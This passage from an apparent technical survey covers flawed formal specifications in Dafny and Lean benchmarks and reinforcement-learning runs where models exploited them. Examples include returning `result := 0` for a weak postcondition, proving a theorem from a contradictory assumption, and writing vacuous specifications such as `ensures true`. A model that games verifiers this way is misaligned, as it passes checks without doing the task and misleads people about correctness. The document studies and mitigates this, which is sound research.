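  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

A specification for a sorting method can require that the output be in order but mistakenly omit the requirement that it hold the same elements as the input. Dafny then accepts a method that returns an empty list when given [3, 1, 2], because an empty list has no two elements in the wrong order.

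A specification that requires only sorted output is easy to repair badly. If it also requires the output to have the input's length, a program can return a list of zeros. If it further requires the same values to occur in both lists, a program can turn [3, 3, 1] into [1, 1, 3], when the right answer is [1, 3, 3]. The line `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)` prevents both errors, because a multiset records how many times each value occurs.

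Published benchmarks contain specifications as loose as the one above. In *DafnyCert*, Silva, Amaral and colleagues (2026) examined VeriEquivBench, a collection of LeetCode programming problems translated into Dafny. One task is to compute how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but its only postcondition is that the result is at least zero. When they replaced the whole program with `result := 0`, Dafny accepted it, even though the right answer is 462 for a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1.

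Experts leave such gaps too. IronFleet is a distributed system written and verified in Dafny. Its code carried out each client request exactly once, but its specification did not require that. Silva and colleagues recount how other researchers used a small patch to disable the code that removes duplicate requests, and the system still verified.

A vacuous specification accepts every program. This usually happens by accident, as in a method that should return the smallest element of a list in strictly increasing order:

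```
method Smallest(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  requires forall i, j :: 0 <= i < |a| && 0 <= j < |a| ==> a[i] < a[j]
  ensures m == a[0]
{
  m := 1000;
}
```

The second precondition is missing the condition `i < j`, so when `i` and `j` are equal, it requires an element to be smaller than itself. No non-empty list satisfies it. Dafny has to prove the postcondition only for inputs that meet the preconditions, and there are none. The formula for weakness also misses this flaw because it needs at least one allowed input.

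*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a subtler contradiction in an early version of CombiBench, a set of combinatorics problems in Lean. One theorem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is $N$. The formal version expressed "shortest" by assuming that no number below $N$ is a period. But Lean's library counts zero as a period of every word, because shifting a word by zero places leaves it unchanged. The assumptions therefore contradict each other, so any conclusion can be proved from them.

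### Specifications that exclude too much

A stricter postcondition requires more of the program, but a stricter precondition requires less, because the program may do anything on inputs the precondition excludes. The specification below is for a method that returns the largest element of a list.

```
method Max(a: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |a| > 0
  requires forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] > 0
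  ensures m in a
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |a| ==> a[i] <= m
```

A common mistake is to start the running maximum at zero. A program with that mistake still meets this specification, because the second `requires` line allows only positive elements. On [−5, −2], the program returns 0 instead of −2. If the author meant the method to work for all integers, that line keeps the verifier from catching the bug.

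An overly strict postcondition can make the verifier reject correct programs. Suppose the sorting specification required the output to have the same multiset of elements as the input, but ordered them with `<` instead of `<=`. No strictly increasing list contains 3 twice, so the input [3, 1, 3] would have no acceptable output, and Dafny would reject every program, including a correct sort.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates both directions with one task. The program must return the first position of a key in a sorted array, or −1 if the key is absent. The paper gives four flawed specifications and a case that exposes each one.

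| Flaw | Case that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition requires a strictly increasing array | [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] is a valid input | A program that fails on repeated values can verify |
| Precondition does not require a sorted array | [3, 2, 3] is not a valid input | A correct binary search fails, because its proof needs the order |
| Postcondition has no case for an absent key | Key 24 in the first array should give −1 | No program can verify |
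| Postcondition accepts any position of the key | Position 3 for key 20, which first occurs at 1 | A program that returns a later position can verify |

### Notation that changes the meaning

Lean requires an ordinary function to return a value for every input, so its libraries assign fixed values where an operation would otherwise be undefined. On the natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0. Dividing by zero gives 0, and so does taking the real square root of a negative number. These conventions make many proofs shorter, but an author who copies a formula from a textbook can end up stating something different from what the textbook means.

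```
def change (before after : Nat) : Int := Int.ofNat (after - before)

theorem change_correct (before after : Nat) :
    change before after = Int.ofNat (after - before) := rfl
```

A function is meant to report how much a balance changed, but its Lean specification subtracts the balances as natural numbers and only then converts the result to an integer. If the balance falls from 3 to 2, the answer should be −1, but the specification requires 0, because natural-number subtraction in Lean never goes below 0. The specification is too weak, because Lean accepts a program that returns 0, and also too strong, because nobody could prove the theorem for a program that returned −1. Dafny avoids most mistakes of this type, since it computes 2 − 3 as −1 and reports an error if a specification might divide by zero.

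Truncated subtraction, which gives 0 when the result would be negative, can make a true statement false. In one example from Ammanamanchi and colleagues, $P = t^2 - 12t + 180$ for whole numbers $t$ from 1 to 6, and the theorem is that $P = 160$ exactly when $t = 2$. On the natural numbers, $t^2 - 12t$ is 0 for all six values, so $P$ is always 180 and the theorem cannot be proved.

A formal theorem can be vacuous because its assumptions fail to exclude zero. One example assumes that, for every positive $n$, the terms $a_d$ of a sequence add up to $2^n$ when $d$ runs over the divisors of $n$. The Lean version omits the condition that $n$ is positive. Lean's library gives zero no divisors, so at $n = 0$ the assumption becomes $0 = 1$. No sequence can satisfy it, so the theorem is vacuously true.

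Missing brackets cause similar trouble. Suppose a program should add one to every element of a list `xs`, and its specification in Lean reads:

```
∀ i, out.length = xs.length ∧ i < xs.length → out[i]! = xs[i]! + 1
```

The author means that the two lists have the same length and that each element is one larger. Lean treats everything before the arrow, including the part about length, as the condition. If the program returns an empty list for a non-empty input, the condition is false and the specification holds.

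Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, found errors of this type in 12 of the 161 tasks in CLEVER, a benchmark of short programming problems in Lean. In another 15 tasks, the specification uses "and" where "if" was needed. For an integer `n`, the formula `0 ≤ n ∧ out = 2 * n` is false whenever `n` is negative, so no program can satisfy it on all inputs. With `→` in place of `∧`, the formula would allow any output when `n` is negative.

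### Why the verifier does not notice

The formula that a verifier proves contains $\mathrm{Pre}$, $\mathrm{Post}$ and the program $P$, but not $D$ or $I$. For example, one task might ask for any position of a key and another for its first position. The postcondition `arr[pos] == key` is right for the first task and too weak for the second, but the verifier receives the same file in both cases, so it must return the same verdict. A faster solver or a more trustworthy kernel would not change that.

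Contradictory preconditions are an exception in principle, because they are a logical fault in the specification itself, which a tool can check for without a description of the intention. Ordinary verification does not check for them, and they only make the proof easier.

The main sign of a faulty specification is a proof that nobody can finish, though a specification that is too weak doesn't produce this sign. *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build verified software repositories, describes specifications that no program can satisfy and sets of specifications that contradict one another. Such errors can pass type-checking, builds and review by the benchmark's curators, and then surface when an agent attempts the proof.

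Sosso and colleagues identified 81 CLEVER tasks with a flawed specification or helper definition. Their strongest agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, still proved a program correct for 34 of them. It succeeded on 13 of the 17 tasks whose flaw loosened the specification and on 21 of the other 64. The researchers inferred from each flaw's type whether it loosened the specification, so the split is approximate.

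### Defects in theorem benchmarks

Ammanamanchi and colleagues audited five collections of theorems in Lean: miniF2F, ProofNet, FormalMath, CombiBench and ProverBench. Other groups have ported, corrected and re-released some of these, so the audit covered 13 variants with about 10,000 statements. Automatic checkers produced 4,833 findings. For 398 of them, the checkers also supplied a certificate that Lean can verify, such as a counterexample or a proof that the hypotheses contradict each other.

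Most of the checkers look for places where Lean's default values could apply. When a checker finds $a - b$ on natural numbers, it runs Lean's automatic tactics to try to prove $b \le a$ from the theorem's hypotheses, and it reports a finding only if they fail. For a division, it tries to prove that the divisor is not zero. Unprotected divisions account for 1,518 findings and natural-number subtractions for 796. Two other checkers look for small concrete values that refute the theorem and for a contradiction among its hypotheses.

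A finding without a certificate is only a warning. The tactics can miss a condition that is part of a variable's type, for example, when a theorem uses the type of positive real numbers instead of stating separately that the number is positive. Ammanamanchi and colleagues labelled 55 ProverBench warnings by hand and found that 13 were false alarms.

The certified total also overstates how many theorems are wrong. Half of it, 199 findings, consists of ProverBench declarations that assert a claim as an axiom. This is a fault in how the dataset was packaged and does not mean the claim is misstated. The audit counts some problems several times, since seven of the 13 variants are versions of miniF2F. FormalMath gives a cleaner rate of 141 certified findings in 5,560 statements, about one for every 40, with no axioms among the findings.

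The true defect rate is probably higher, because these checkers cannot detect when a sound theorem states the wrong problem. For example, one Olympiad question asks for a proof of an inequality and for the cases in which equality holds, but a widely used version in miniF2F states only the inequality.

Flaws in formal statements can raise or lower a prover's score. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 statements with certified flaws and ran two provers on both versions. Neither prover solved any of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected statements and the other solved two. In GRPO training, every attempt in an unprovable statement's group would fail. Conversely, pass rates fell when Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested provers on a repaired version of ProofNet, with its weakened statements restored to full strength.

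### Defects in program benchmarks

Theorem benchmarks are only a rough guide to program specifications, which also have to describe inputs, outputs and edge cases. Several groups have checked program benchmarks directly, and their results vary greatly depending on the method.

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) reports random tests of the specifications in CLEVER and Verina, using an automatic prover as well on Verina. Sosso and colleagues had three AI agents write their own specification for each CLEVER task and try to prove it equivalent to the official one. Silva and colleagues searched two Dafny benchmarks for pairs of programs that both verify but return different outputs for the same input. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reports inspecting solved tasks by hand, five chosen at random for each language and data source.

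| Benchmark | Method | Flawed specifications |
|---|---|---|
| Verina | Random tests and a prover | 16 of 189 (8.5%) |
| CLEVER | Random tests | 17 of 161 (10.6%) |
| CLEVER | Comparison with agents' specifications | 80 of 161 (49.7%) |
| Dafny-Synthesis | Pairs of verified programs | 19 of 185 labelled strong (10.3%) |
| VeriEquivBench, one method per file | Pairs of verified programs | 252 of 359 labelled strong (70.2%) |
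| Vericoding | Hand inspection of solved tasks | About 9% too weak, another 15% poorly translated |

The two figures for CLEVER differ by a factor of nearly five, and the higher one is more reliable. Sosso and colleagues sent each finding to CLEVER's authors, who reviewed and accepted all of them. The random tests took their inputs from the benchmark's test cases, which are mostly ordinary and valid. A misplaced "and" often causes errors only on invalid inputs, such as a negative length, so those tests would probably miss it.

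People wrote CLEVER's specifications by hand, and 48 of the 80 flawed ones contain slips in the use of Lean, such as the bracket and "and" errors above. In 21 of the 80, the formula describes a different problem from the English text. In 13 other tasks, the official specification was sound but the English allowed another reading. One task elsewhere in the benchmark asks for dates in the form mm-dd-yyyy but does not specify whether a single-digit month is acceptable. In such a case the author's intention $I$ is unsettled, and no formula can be faithful to it until someone decides whether it is.

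Silva and colleagues count a specification as weak if it allows more than one output for some input. This test doesn't depend on what the specification was meant to say, so it would also flag a correct specification for a task with several right answers, such as finding any position of a key. For tasks with one right answer, which are common in these benchmarks, a flagged specification is definitely too weak, because it accepts at least one wrong output.

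Language models wrote the VeriEquivBench specifications, which may help explain its high rate. Silva and colleagues also read ten tasks where the benchmark had wrongly labelled a specification weak, and in five of them the version labelled strong had no postcondition. Human annotators labelled the Dafny-Synthesis specifications, and they were wrong about one in ten of those they called strong.

The Vericoding percentages come from a small sample that contains only solved tasks. A weak specification is easier to satisfy, so solved tasks probably include a larger share of them than the benchmark as a whole. The sample also leaves out specifications that are too strong, since nobody solves those. Many of the weak Verus specifications had lost part of their meaning in translation from Dafny.

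VeriContest, a set of competitive-programming problems in Rust, shows what careful review can achieve. Experts reviewed its specifications, and *VeriContest* (2026) credits four people with finding problems in them through automated tools and checking them by hand. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) restated all 1,007 specifications for Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 proved that every official solution meets its specification. If the restatements are faithful, none of the original specifications rejects its official solution, which an online judge had already accepted.

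Those proofs do not rule out weak specifications, which are easier to prove. The evidence on weakness comes from test suites that pair correct cases with deliberately altered ones. In 658 problems the restated specification accepted every correct case and rejected every altered one. For the other 349, where the suites were inconclusive, Serbanuta and colleagues mostly compared the restated specification with the original, which cannot show whether the original was right.

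Training data is seldom checked this carefully. Tan, for example, removed underspecified tasks from a Dafny training set only after the models had begun to exploit them.

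## What models learned when trained on flawed specifications

Tan discovered the weak specifications by reading the output of a model trained on them. The tasks came from APPS, a collection of problems from programming-contest and practice websites, which the Vericoding benchmark had translated into Dafny. Some prompts also contained helper functions. Tan reports 618 training prompts and 265 held-out ones, a total of 883, but the benchmark lists only 677 APPS tasks in Dafny. The run possibly used a larger release that included tasks the benchmark's quality checks later removed.

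### The first run

The model had 7 billion parameters and wrote eight programs for each training prompt. A script gave each program a reward of 1 if it built and verified, 0.1 if it built but did not verify, and 0 otherwise. Programs that changed a precondition or postcondition, or switched verification off, also got 0.

Training ran for 500 steps and called the verifier about 200,000 times. The average reward on held-out tasks rose from 0.022 to 0.581 at step 430, then fell to 0.539 by step 500. The reward on training tasks kept rising over those last 70 steps, from 0.595 to 0.752, so the model was probably overfitting.

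Tan's abstract writes these figures as percentages, 2.2% and 58.1%, but a staged reward is not a pass rate. If a share $v$ of programs verifies and a share $b$ only builds, the average reward is $R = v + 0.1\,b$. Since $v + b$ cannot exceed 1,

$$\frac{R - 0.1}{0.9} \;\le\; v \;\le\; R.$$

At the best checkpoint, between 53.4% and 58.1% of the held-out programs verified. The correction is small here, but it matters for the later, lower scores.

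### Returning zero and calling the answer

The training script logged the model's programs for five held-out prompts at every evaluation. As training went on, these programs became short and hardly changed between checkpoints. Tan describes some of them as specification hacking, which means passing the verifier by exploiting a flaw in the specification instead of doing the intended task.

One of the five tasks, Cowbell Packing, takes two integers and a list. Its only postcondition is `result >= 0`, and the model's whole program was `result := 0`. Dafny correctly accepted this program because it satisfies the postcondition for every input.

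Another task asks for the area of a farm that remains after two roads cross it. In simplified form, with the preconditions left out, the task and the model's answer look like this:

```
function FarmArea(w: int, h: int): int { w * h - w - h + 1 }

method Solve(w: int, h: int) returns (area: int)
  ensures area == FarmArea(w, h)
{
  area := FarmArea(w, h);
}
```

The specification contains a function that computes the answer, and the model calls it. Tan counts this as specification hacking too, under the name specification leakage, although the program returns the right area for every farm. The model earns full reward without working out a method, so it learns little that would help on a task with no such function. The code can also be slow if the specification defines the result with an inefficient recursion. A task's author can block the direct call by marking the function `ghost`, since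 Dafny does not let compiled code call ghost functions, but a model could still copy a formula as short as this one into its own code.

So only the cowbell program was wrong and still earned full reward. Tan describes a third pattern, in which the model settled on templates that built but did not verify, which earned the 0.1 reward.

Five prompts out of 265 are far too few to estimate how much of the 58.1% came from weak specifications, and Tan calls the inspection diagnostic, not exhaustive. The thesis defines "hack rate" as the share of accepted programs that altered the specification or used an escape hatch. The cowbell program did neither, so it would count as a genuine success under that measure.

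The benchmark's own hand inspection, described above, found weak specifications in about 9% of solved tasks. Even if the share in Tan's training set was no higher, these tasks could have had an outsized effect early in training, because GRPO learns most from groups of attempts that contain both successes and failures. Suppose the untrained model solves a soundly specified task once in a thousand attempts, but satisfies a weak specification once in ten with a trivial answer such as `result := 0`. With eight attempts per task, the group would be mixed 0.8% of the time for the sound task and 57% of the time for the weak one. At the start, when almost none of the model's code verified, most of what it learned may therefore have come from the specifications that were easiest to satisfy.

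### Filtering the tasks

To address this, Tan had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 give every Dafny task in the Vericoding benchmark separate scores from 0 to 3 for how faithfully the specification matched the English description, how much of the solution it leaked, and how difficult the task was. Tan kept tasks that scored at least 2 for faithfulness and at least 1 for difficulty. The thesis's formula for this filter lists faithfulness twice and omits leakage, but Tan says some leakage was allowed, so the limit was probably 1.

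The filter cut 2,334 tasks to 1,149, with 919 for training and 230 for testing. It kept only 29% of the APPS tasks, compared with 58% of the rest. The filter also removed sound tasks that were easy, so these shares do not measure how many specifications were flawed. The ratings came from one model, and Tan does not report checking them against human ratings.

Training the 7-billion-parameter model on the filtered tasks went much worse. Held-out reward rose from 0.003 to 0.247 at step 120, then fell to 0.097 at step 150, when the run ended. Training reward also fell, from 0.197 to 0.090, so overfitting does not explain the decline.

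Tan interprets the lower scores as a sign that the reward had become a more accurate measure of correctness. That is plausible, but the scores would probably have dropped even if no specification had been weak, because the new tasks were harder by design and the model now had to return its code as JSON.

The final figure may also overstate the model's success. A model whose programs always built but never verified would earn exactly 0.1. By the inequality above, the share of programs that verified at the end could have been from zero to 9.7%. Tan does not report repeating the earlier search for trivial programs on the filtered runs, so it is also unclear how many of the remaining successes relied on weak specifications that the filter had missed.

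### Four attempts and a larger model

Tan's last training run used a 30-billion-parameter model and let it try each task up to four times. After a failure, the next prompt contained the original task, the latest program and Dafny's error messages, but none of the earlier attempts. The reward was smaller for later successes:

| Result of an attempt | Reward |
|---|---|
| Verifies on attempt $t$ | $0.75^{\,t-1}$ |
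| Builds but does not verify | 0.1 |
| Does not build | 0 |
| Is not valid JSON | −0.1 |
| Alters the specification or bypasses the verifier | −0.5 |

A program that verified on the first attempt received a reward of 1, and one that verified on the fourth received about 0.42. The reward was slightly lower for very long answers.

Before training, the model verified 5.4% of the held-out tasks within four attempts. It verified 32.5% at its best checkpoint and 31.1% at the end of training.

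The thesis's abstract describes this result as an improvement in the verified pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. But the 9.7% is an average staged reward, not a pass rate, and it is the final score of the earlier run, which gave a model less than a quarter of the size one attempt per task. Tan lists the differences in model, infrastructure, reward and number of attempts among the limitations and says the comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback. The fair starting point is the larger model's 5.4%, which makes the gain about 26 points.

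Part of that gain came from learning the output format. At the start, about 70% of the model's held-out answers were not valid JSON, and by the end only 1% to 2% were. The share that built rose from about 5% to 67%, and the share of individual answers that verified rose from 1% or 2% to about 10%.

The model did not learn to repair its proofs. In Tan's logs of 320 held-out episodes, its first attempt verified in 87, and it later reached a verified program in three of the other 233. In training, when its first attempt failed, it went on to submit an empty or nearly empty program more than half the time.

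In one such episode, the model wrote a reasonable loop to find the highest-ranked type in a list. Its invariant required the current best to be among the first `i` elements, which is false when `i` is zero because there are no elements yet. Dafny reported that the invariant did not hold on entry. The usual fix is to start the loop at the second element, but the model sent back empty code three times.

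Tan's reward may have contributed to this. It gave 0.1 to any program that built but did not verify, so a program missing only one invariant needed for its proof scored no higher than an empty one that built. Ma and colleagues designed their graded reward to score such programs differently.

### A theorem with a false assumption

Proof assistants have the same problem when a theorem is misstated. In *ProverBench* (2025), a discussion thread that Jason Rute opened on the Lean community's chat site, Thomas Zhu described a proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a Lean theorem-proving model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The problem, from miniF2F, assumes that

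$$\left(11^{1/4}\right)^{3x-3} = \tfrac{1}{5}$$

and asks for the value of a similar expression. In the Lean version, the 1/4 in the exponent is a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since $11^0$ is 1, and every power of 1 is 1, the assumption says that 1 equals 1/5. Anything follows from that, including the stated answer.

DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used the `exfalso` tactic to discard the original goal and derived the contradiction from the assumption. Lean correctly accepted the proof as valid, but the proof contains no algebra about powers of 11.

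Zhu suggested that the model may have learned to recognise and exploit such errors during reinforcement learning, but this is a conjecture. Human proofs ordinarily use the technique of deriving a contradiction from the assumptions, so the model could have learned it from its other training data. Kimina-Prover, a competing model also trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, did not find the proof. The case does show that a capable prover can find such a flaw without a hint. If the theorem had been a training task, the proof would have earned full reward.

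### Why more training on the same task cannot help

A weak specification can let a wrong program earn the same reward as the intended one. In the cowbell task, the program that returns zero and a program that computes the right answer both satisfy `result >= 0` on every input. The reward depends only on whether the verifier accepts the proof, so both programs can earn 1.

Suppose the verifier accepts four programs in a group of eight attempts, and three of them return zero while one computes the right answer. Each accepted program gets an advantage of +1, and each rejected program gets −1. Three of the accepted programs then push the model towards returning zero, and only one pushes it towards the right answer.

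The imbalance can feed on itself. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed reinforcement learning with a fixed verifier that accepts some wrong answers. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt, and $q$ the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. For a model that chooses among only three programs (one right, one wrong but accepted, and one rejected), their general result reduces to

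$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q}{1-q} = p\,(1-p)\,(2q-1).$$

If more than half of the accepted programs are wrong ($q > 1/2$), the right-hand side is positive and their share grows. The process slows as $p$ approaches 1, because the verifier then accepts nearly everything and the reward no longer pushes the model to change. By then the model may have almost stopped writing the correct program. The trivial program will often start with the larger share, since it is one line long and needs no invariants.

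In a real network, the programs share parameters, so an update that favours one also affects the others. Moya and colleagues' full formula has an extra term for this. The term is positive when whatever makes right answers more likely than rejected ones also makes wrong accepted answers more likely than right ones. The share of accepted answers that are wrong can then grow even if it starts below one half. In one of their simulations, 30% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, and correctness improved, then declined. When the starting share was 10%, correctness improved throughout.

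Running more episodes does not reveal which accepted answers are correct. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of training, including every prompt, program, verdict and set of weights, would be statistically the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong, because correctness never enters the calculation. A monitor that uses only the verdicts therefore can't distinguish the two cases. An adjustment to the training that relies on the same record also can't guarantee fewer wrong answers without losing right ones. If the labels "right" and "wrong" were swapped among the accepted answers, the adjustment would be identical, and it would now suppress the right ones.

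Their proofs assume that the verifier accepts every right answer, but program verifiers reject some correct programs because an invariant is missing or the proof times out. The intended program probably needs a loop and a proof about it, so the verifier may reject it, while `result := 0` verifies at once and earns more reward on average.

The graded reward that Ma and colleagues designed would not break the tie either, because the trivial program meets every obligation and leaves the specification unchanged. It would give the cowbell program the maximum score of 3 and an unfinished proof of the correct program at most 1.

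Anybody who read the English description would reject a program that always returns zero, and the theorem does not contradict this. A person or second model that compares the program with the description supplies information about correctness that the verdict lacks. Training on other tasks with sound specifications might also make the model more likely to write the correct program here. A penalty for moving too far from the original model, which Tan switched off, would slow the shift towards trivial programs but would not distinguish them from correct ones.

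A better specification directly changes the reward. If the cowbell task had a postcondition that ruled out zero, every program that returned zero would earn 0 instead of 1, and the same group of eight attempts would push the model towards the right answer.

Labels from outside the verifier can also partly make up for a flawed specification. Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers on test prompts, but 2.2% were correct. They then repeated the training with audits that checked whether accepted answers were correct, and adjusted each update to steer the model away from the wrong ones. Correctness reached 97.2% when they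 audited every accepted answer and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

The researchers built this task to be exploitable, and before reinforcement learning they had trained the model on examples that included wrong answers marked as accepted. The result shows that whether an answer is accepted can have almost nothing to do with whether it is correct, but it is little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training.

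### Evidence from other training runs

No other group appears to have repeated Tan's experiment, in which a model trains on given Dafny specifications and someone then looks for programs that exploit them. The closest work is by Ma and colleagues, whose models trained on DafnyBench's human-written specifications and also had to leave them unchanged. Tan's filter dropped 149 of the 443 DafnyBench tasks in the Vericoding benchmark, though some of those were probably just easy. Some of the programs behind Ma and colleagues' 93.5% verified rate may therefore meet only weak specifications, and this would not be visible in the rate.

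Work on test-based rewards gives indirect evidence on whether a stricter signal produces a better model. *EvolveCoder* (Ruan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly rewrote the tests for a set of coding tasks, using the behaviour of candidate solutions to find gaps. The share of first answers that passed fell from 43.80% to 31.22%, which suggests that the original tests had accepted a lot of wrong code. Training on the resulting tasks raised a 4-billion-parameter model's scores on four other benchmarks by an average of 4.2 points.

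That gain is measured against the model before training, so it does not isolate the effect of stricter tests. Zhang's experiment on MBPP compared stricter and looser tests directly, with a smaller model, and found almost no difference. Neither result applies directly to formal specifications, because three tests on a short exercise still reject a program that always returns zero, unless zero is the right answer each time, whereas a postcondition like `result >= 0` rejects almost nothing.

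The closest parallel to the cowbell program comes from models that write specifications for existing code. In *Re:Form* (2025), a model earned a reward when Dafny confirmed that its specification was consistent with the code, and it learned to write weak specifications that verified trivially. *SpecRL* (2026) addresses this weakness by also rewarding specifications that reject outputs the code could never produce. In these experiments the model created the flaw itself, whereas Tan's model found flaws already in its training tasks.

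## Training models to write the specification themselves

In Tan's runs, the task supplied the specification and the model wrote the program. The simplest way to train a model to write specifications is to reverse this by giving it a finished program and having it write a specification that Dafny can prove the program meets. Because the program is fixed, the model can make the proof easier only by writing a weaker specification.

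Suppose a model could write five postconditions for a program, and each has a 90% chance of verifying, independently of the others. With all five, the file verifies 59% of the time ($0.9^5$). With one it verifies 90% of the time, and with `ensures true` it always verifies. If the reward is 1 whenever the file verifies, the model therefore maximizes its expected reward by writing a specification that guarantees nothing. A contradictory precondition such as `requires false` earns the same reward.

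Such specifications are true but useless to calling code, which, as in the earlier absolute-value example, can rely only on what the specification promises.

### Comparing with a reference

*Re:Form* trained Qwen models of five sizes on this task. The model receives a Dafny program without specifications or proof annotations and returns the whole program with both added. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated more than 16,000 of the programs in the dataset from Python into Dafny and wrote their specifications, with up to ten rounds of repair until Dafny accepted the result. Training began with a short round of supervised fine-tuning, followed by GRPO with one reward for output that compiles and another for output that verifies.

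The models learned to leave out clauses that were hard to prove. Some of their postconditions, such as `ensures 500 <= 5000`, would be true of any program. The researchers therefore added a third reward, which compares the model's specification with Claude's. Write $\mathrm{Pre}^*$ and $\mathrm{Post}^*$ for Claude's reference conditions. The model earns the reward if Dafny can prove two implications for every input $x$ and output $y$:

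$$\mathrm{Pre}^*(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Pre}(x), \qquad \mathrm{Pre}^*(x) \wedge \mathrm{Post}(x,y) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}^*(x,y).$$

One test requires the model's precondition to allow every input the reference specification allows, so `requires false` fails. A second test requires the model's postcondition to rule out every output the reference rules out, so `ensures true` fails. The postcondition `ensures false` would pass the second test, because a false statement implies anything, but the program would then fail to verify.

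The table shows results on 512 held-out programs. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of outputs that verified, and the second is the percentage whose specification was at least as strong as the reference.

| Model size | Before reinforcement learning | Rewards for compiling and verifying | Comparison reward added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 33.6 / 18.0 | 92.8 / 20.7 | 65.8 / 30.1 |
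| 1.5B | 41.6 / 22.1 | 86.0 / 27.0 | 72.4 / 40.4 |
| 3B | 48.0 / 26.6 | 85.2 / 30.7 | 75.0 / 44.7 |
| 7B | 53.3 / 27.9 | 89.1 / 30.7 | 78.1 / 49.8 |
| 14B | 62.9 / 34.2 | 92.6 / 37.3 | 85.9 / 55.3 |

Without the comparison to the reference specification, the smallest model's verified rate nearly tripled, while its share of strong specifications rose by less than three points. At least 72% of its outputs verified but had specifications that were not as strong as the reference. Adding the comparison lowered the verified rate at every model size and raised the share of strong specifications by 9 to 19 points.

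One program in the study finds a princess, marked `p`, in a square grid. The reference specification assumes that the grid contains a princess and requires the returned cell to contain the `p`. The specification from the model trained without the comparison required only that each coordinate lie between −1 and the edge of the grid, so any cell satisfies it. The specification from the model trained with the comparison also covered grids without a princess, for which the program returns (−1, −1). *Re:Form* presents this specification as strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed it does not rule out a mixed answer such as (−1, 3), which the reference forbids.

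The gain carried over only modestly to DafnyComp, a harder benchmark the researchers built by chaining several LeetCode functions into each program. The 14-billion-parameter model matched or exceeded the reference on 7.7% of 300 programs (about 23), compared with 4.7% (about 14) before reinforcement learning.

The researchers also examined 115 failures of a 3-billion-parameter model trained with the comparison reward. They classified 60 as weak specifications, 51 as unverifiable and 4 as trivial. Three of the trivial specifications were `ensures true`, and the fourth was a condition that a value equals itself.

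Outright cheating therefore seems to be rare once models are rewarded for strong specifications, but the evidence is limited. The researchers report no matching count for a model trained without the comparison, so the size of the drop is unknown. The "weak" group also includes cases where the comparison failed to parse, and a parsing failure is not evidence about strength. The sample contains only failures, so it cannot include a specification that earned full reward because the reference was weak.

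Some reference specifications are weak. *SpecRL* describes a method that searches a list for an item with a given name and returns true or false. The reference requires only that a matching item exist if the method returns true, so a program that always returned false would satisfy it. A model trained with a comparison reward added the condition that the method must return true if the first item matches. The resulting specification was stronger than the reference, so it earned full reward, and the model had no incentive to cover the rest of the list.

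### Outputs the program cannot produce

*SpecRL* replaces the reference with negative tests, each of which pairs an input with an output that the program never returns for it. A language model proposes about five inputs for each program, and a script runs the program to get the real outputs. The language model then suggests three plausible but wrong outputs for each input. For a method that finds the largest element of [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], these might include 14 (the sum) or 3 (a smaller element). A further round adds tests for errors that the existing tests would miss. The finished suites average about 12 tests per program.

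A specification rejects a test if $\mathrm{Pre}(x) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Post}(x,y)$ is false for that pair. If the precondition excludes the input, the formula is true and the specification fails to reject the test, so an overly narrow precondition also lowers the score. The reward adds four parts:

$$r = 0.05\,[\text{readable}] + 0.15\,[\text{compiles}] + 0.30\,[\text{verifies}] + 0.50 \times \text{share of negative tests rejected}.$$

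An attempt that fails at one stage gets no reward for later stages. Attempts that change the program, use `assume`, or contain vacuous clauses such as `ensures true` get 0.

The linear search from the first section shows the effect. It returns the first position of a key, or the array's length if the key is absent. Here are ten negative tests for it:

| Input | Real output | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
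| [4, 7, 7, 2], key 7 | 1 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 9 |
| [6, 8, 1], key 6 | 0 | 1, 3 |
| [5, 9], key 3 | 2 | −1, 0, 1 |

Suppose one attempt requires only that the position be in range:

```
ensures 0 <= pos <= arr.Length
```

It rejects 9 and −1 and accepts the other eight wrong outputs. A second attempt keeps that line and adds two more:

```
ensures pos < arr.Length ==> arr[pos] == key
ensures pos == arr.Length ==>
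  forall j :: 0 <= j < arr.Length ==> arr[j] != key
```

The second specification rejects nine of the ten negative tests. It wrongly accepts position 2 in the first array, which holds a 7 but not the first one. Both specifications are true of the program, so their rewards would be equal if only verification counted. With the negative tests, the first earns $0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.2 = 0.60$ and the second earns $0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.9 = 0.95$.

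The incentive to claim less is smaller but still there. If the second specification compiles but its proof fails, it earns only 0.20. Suppose the model can always prove the first one, and can prove the second with probability $p$. The second has the higher expected reward only if

$$0.95\,p + 0.20\,(1-p) > 0.60,$$

which means that $p$ must exceed about 53%. A model that is poor at proofs still does better with modest claims.

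*SpecRL* trained models of four sizes and tested them on 232 DafnyComp programs, which average 227 lines. It also trained models with its own version of the *Re:Form* comparison reward. The table shows the average percentage of negative tests that a single attempt rejected, and the verified rate for the models trained on negative tests.

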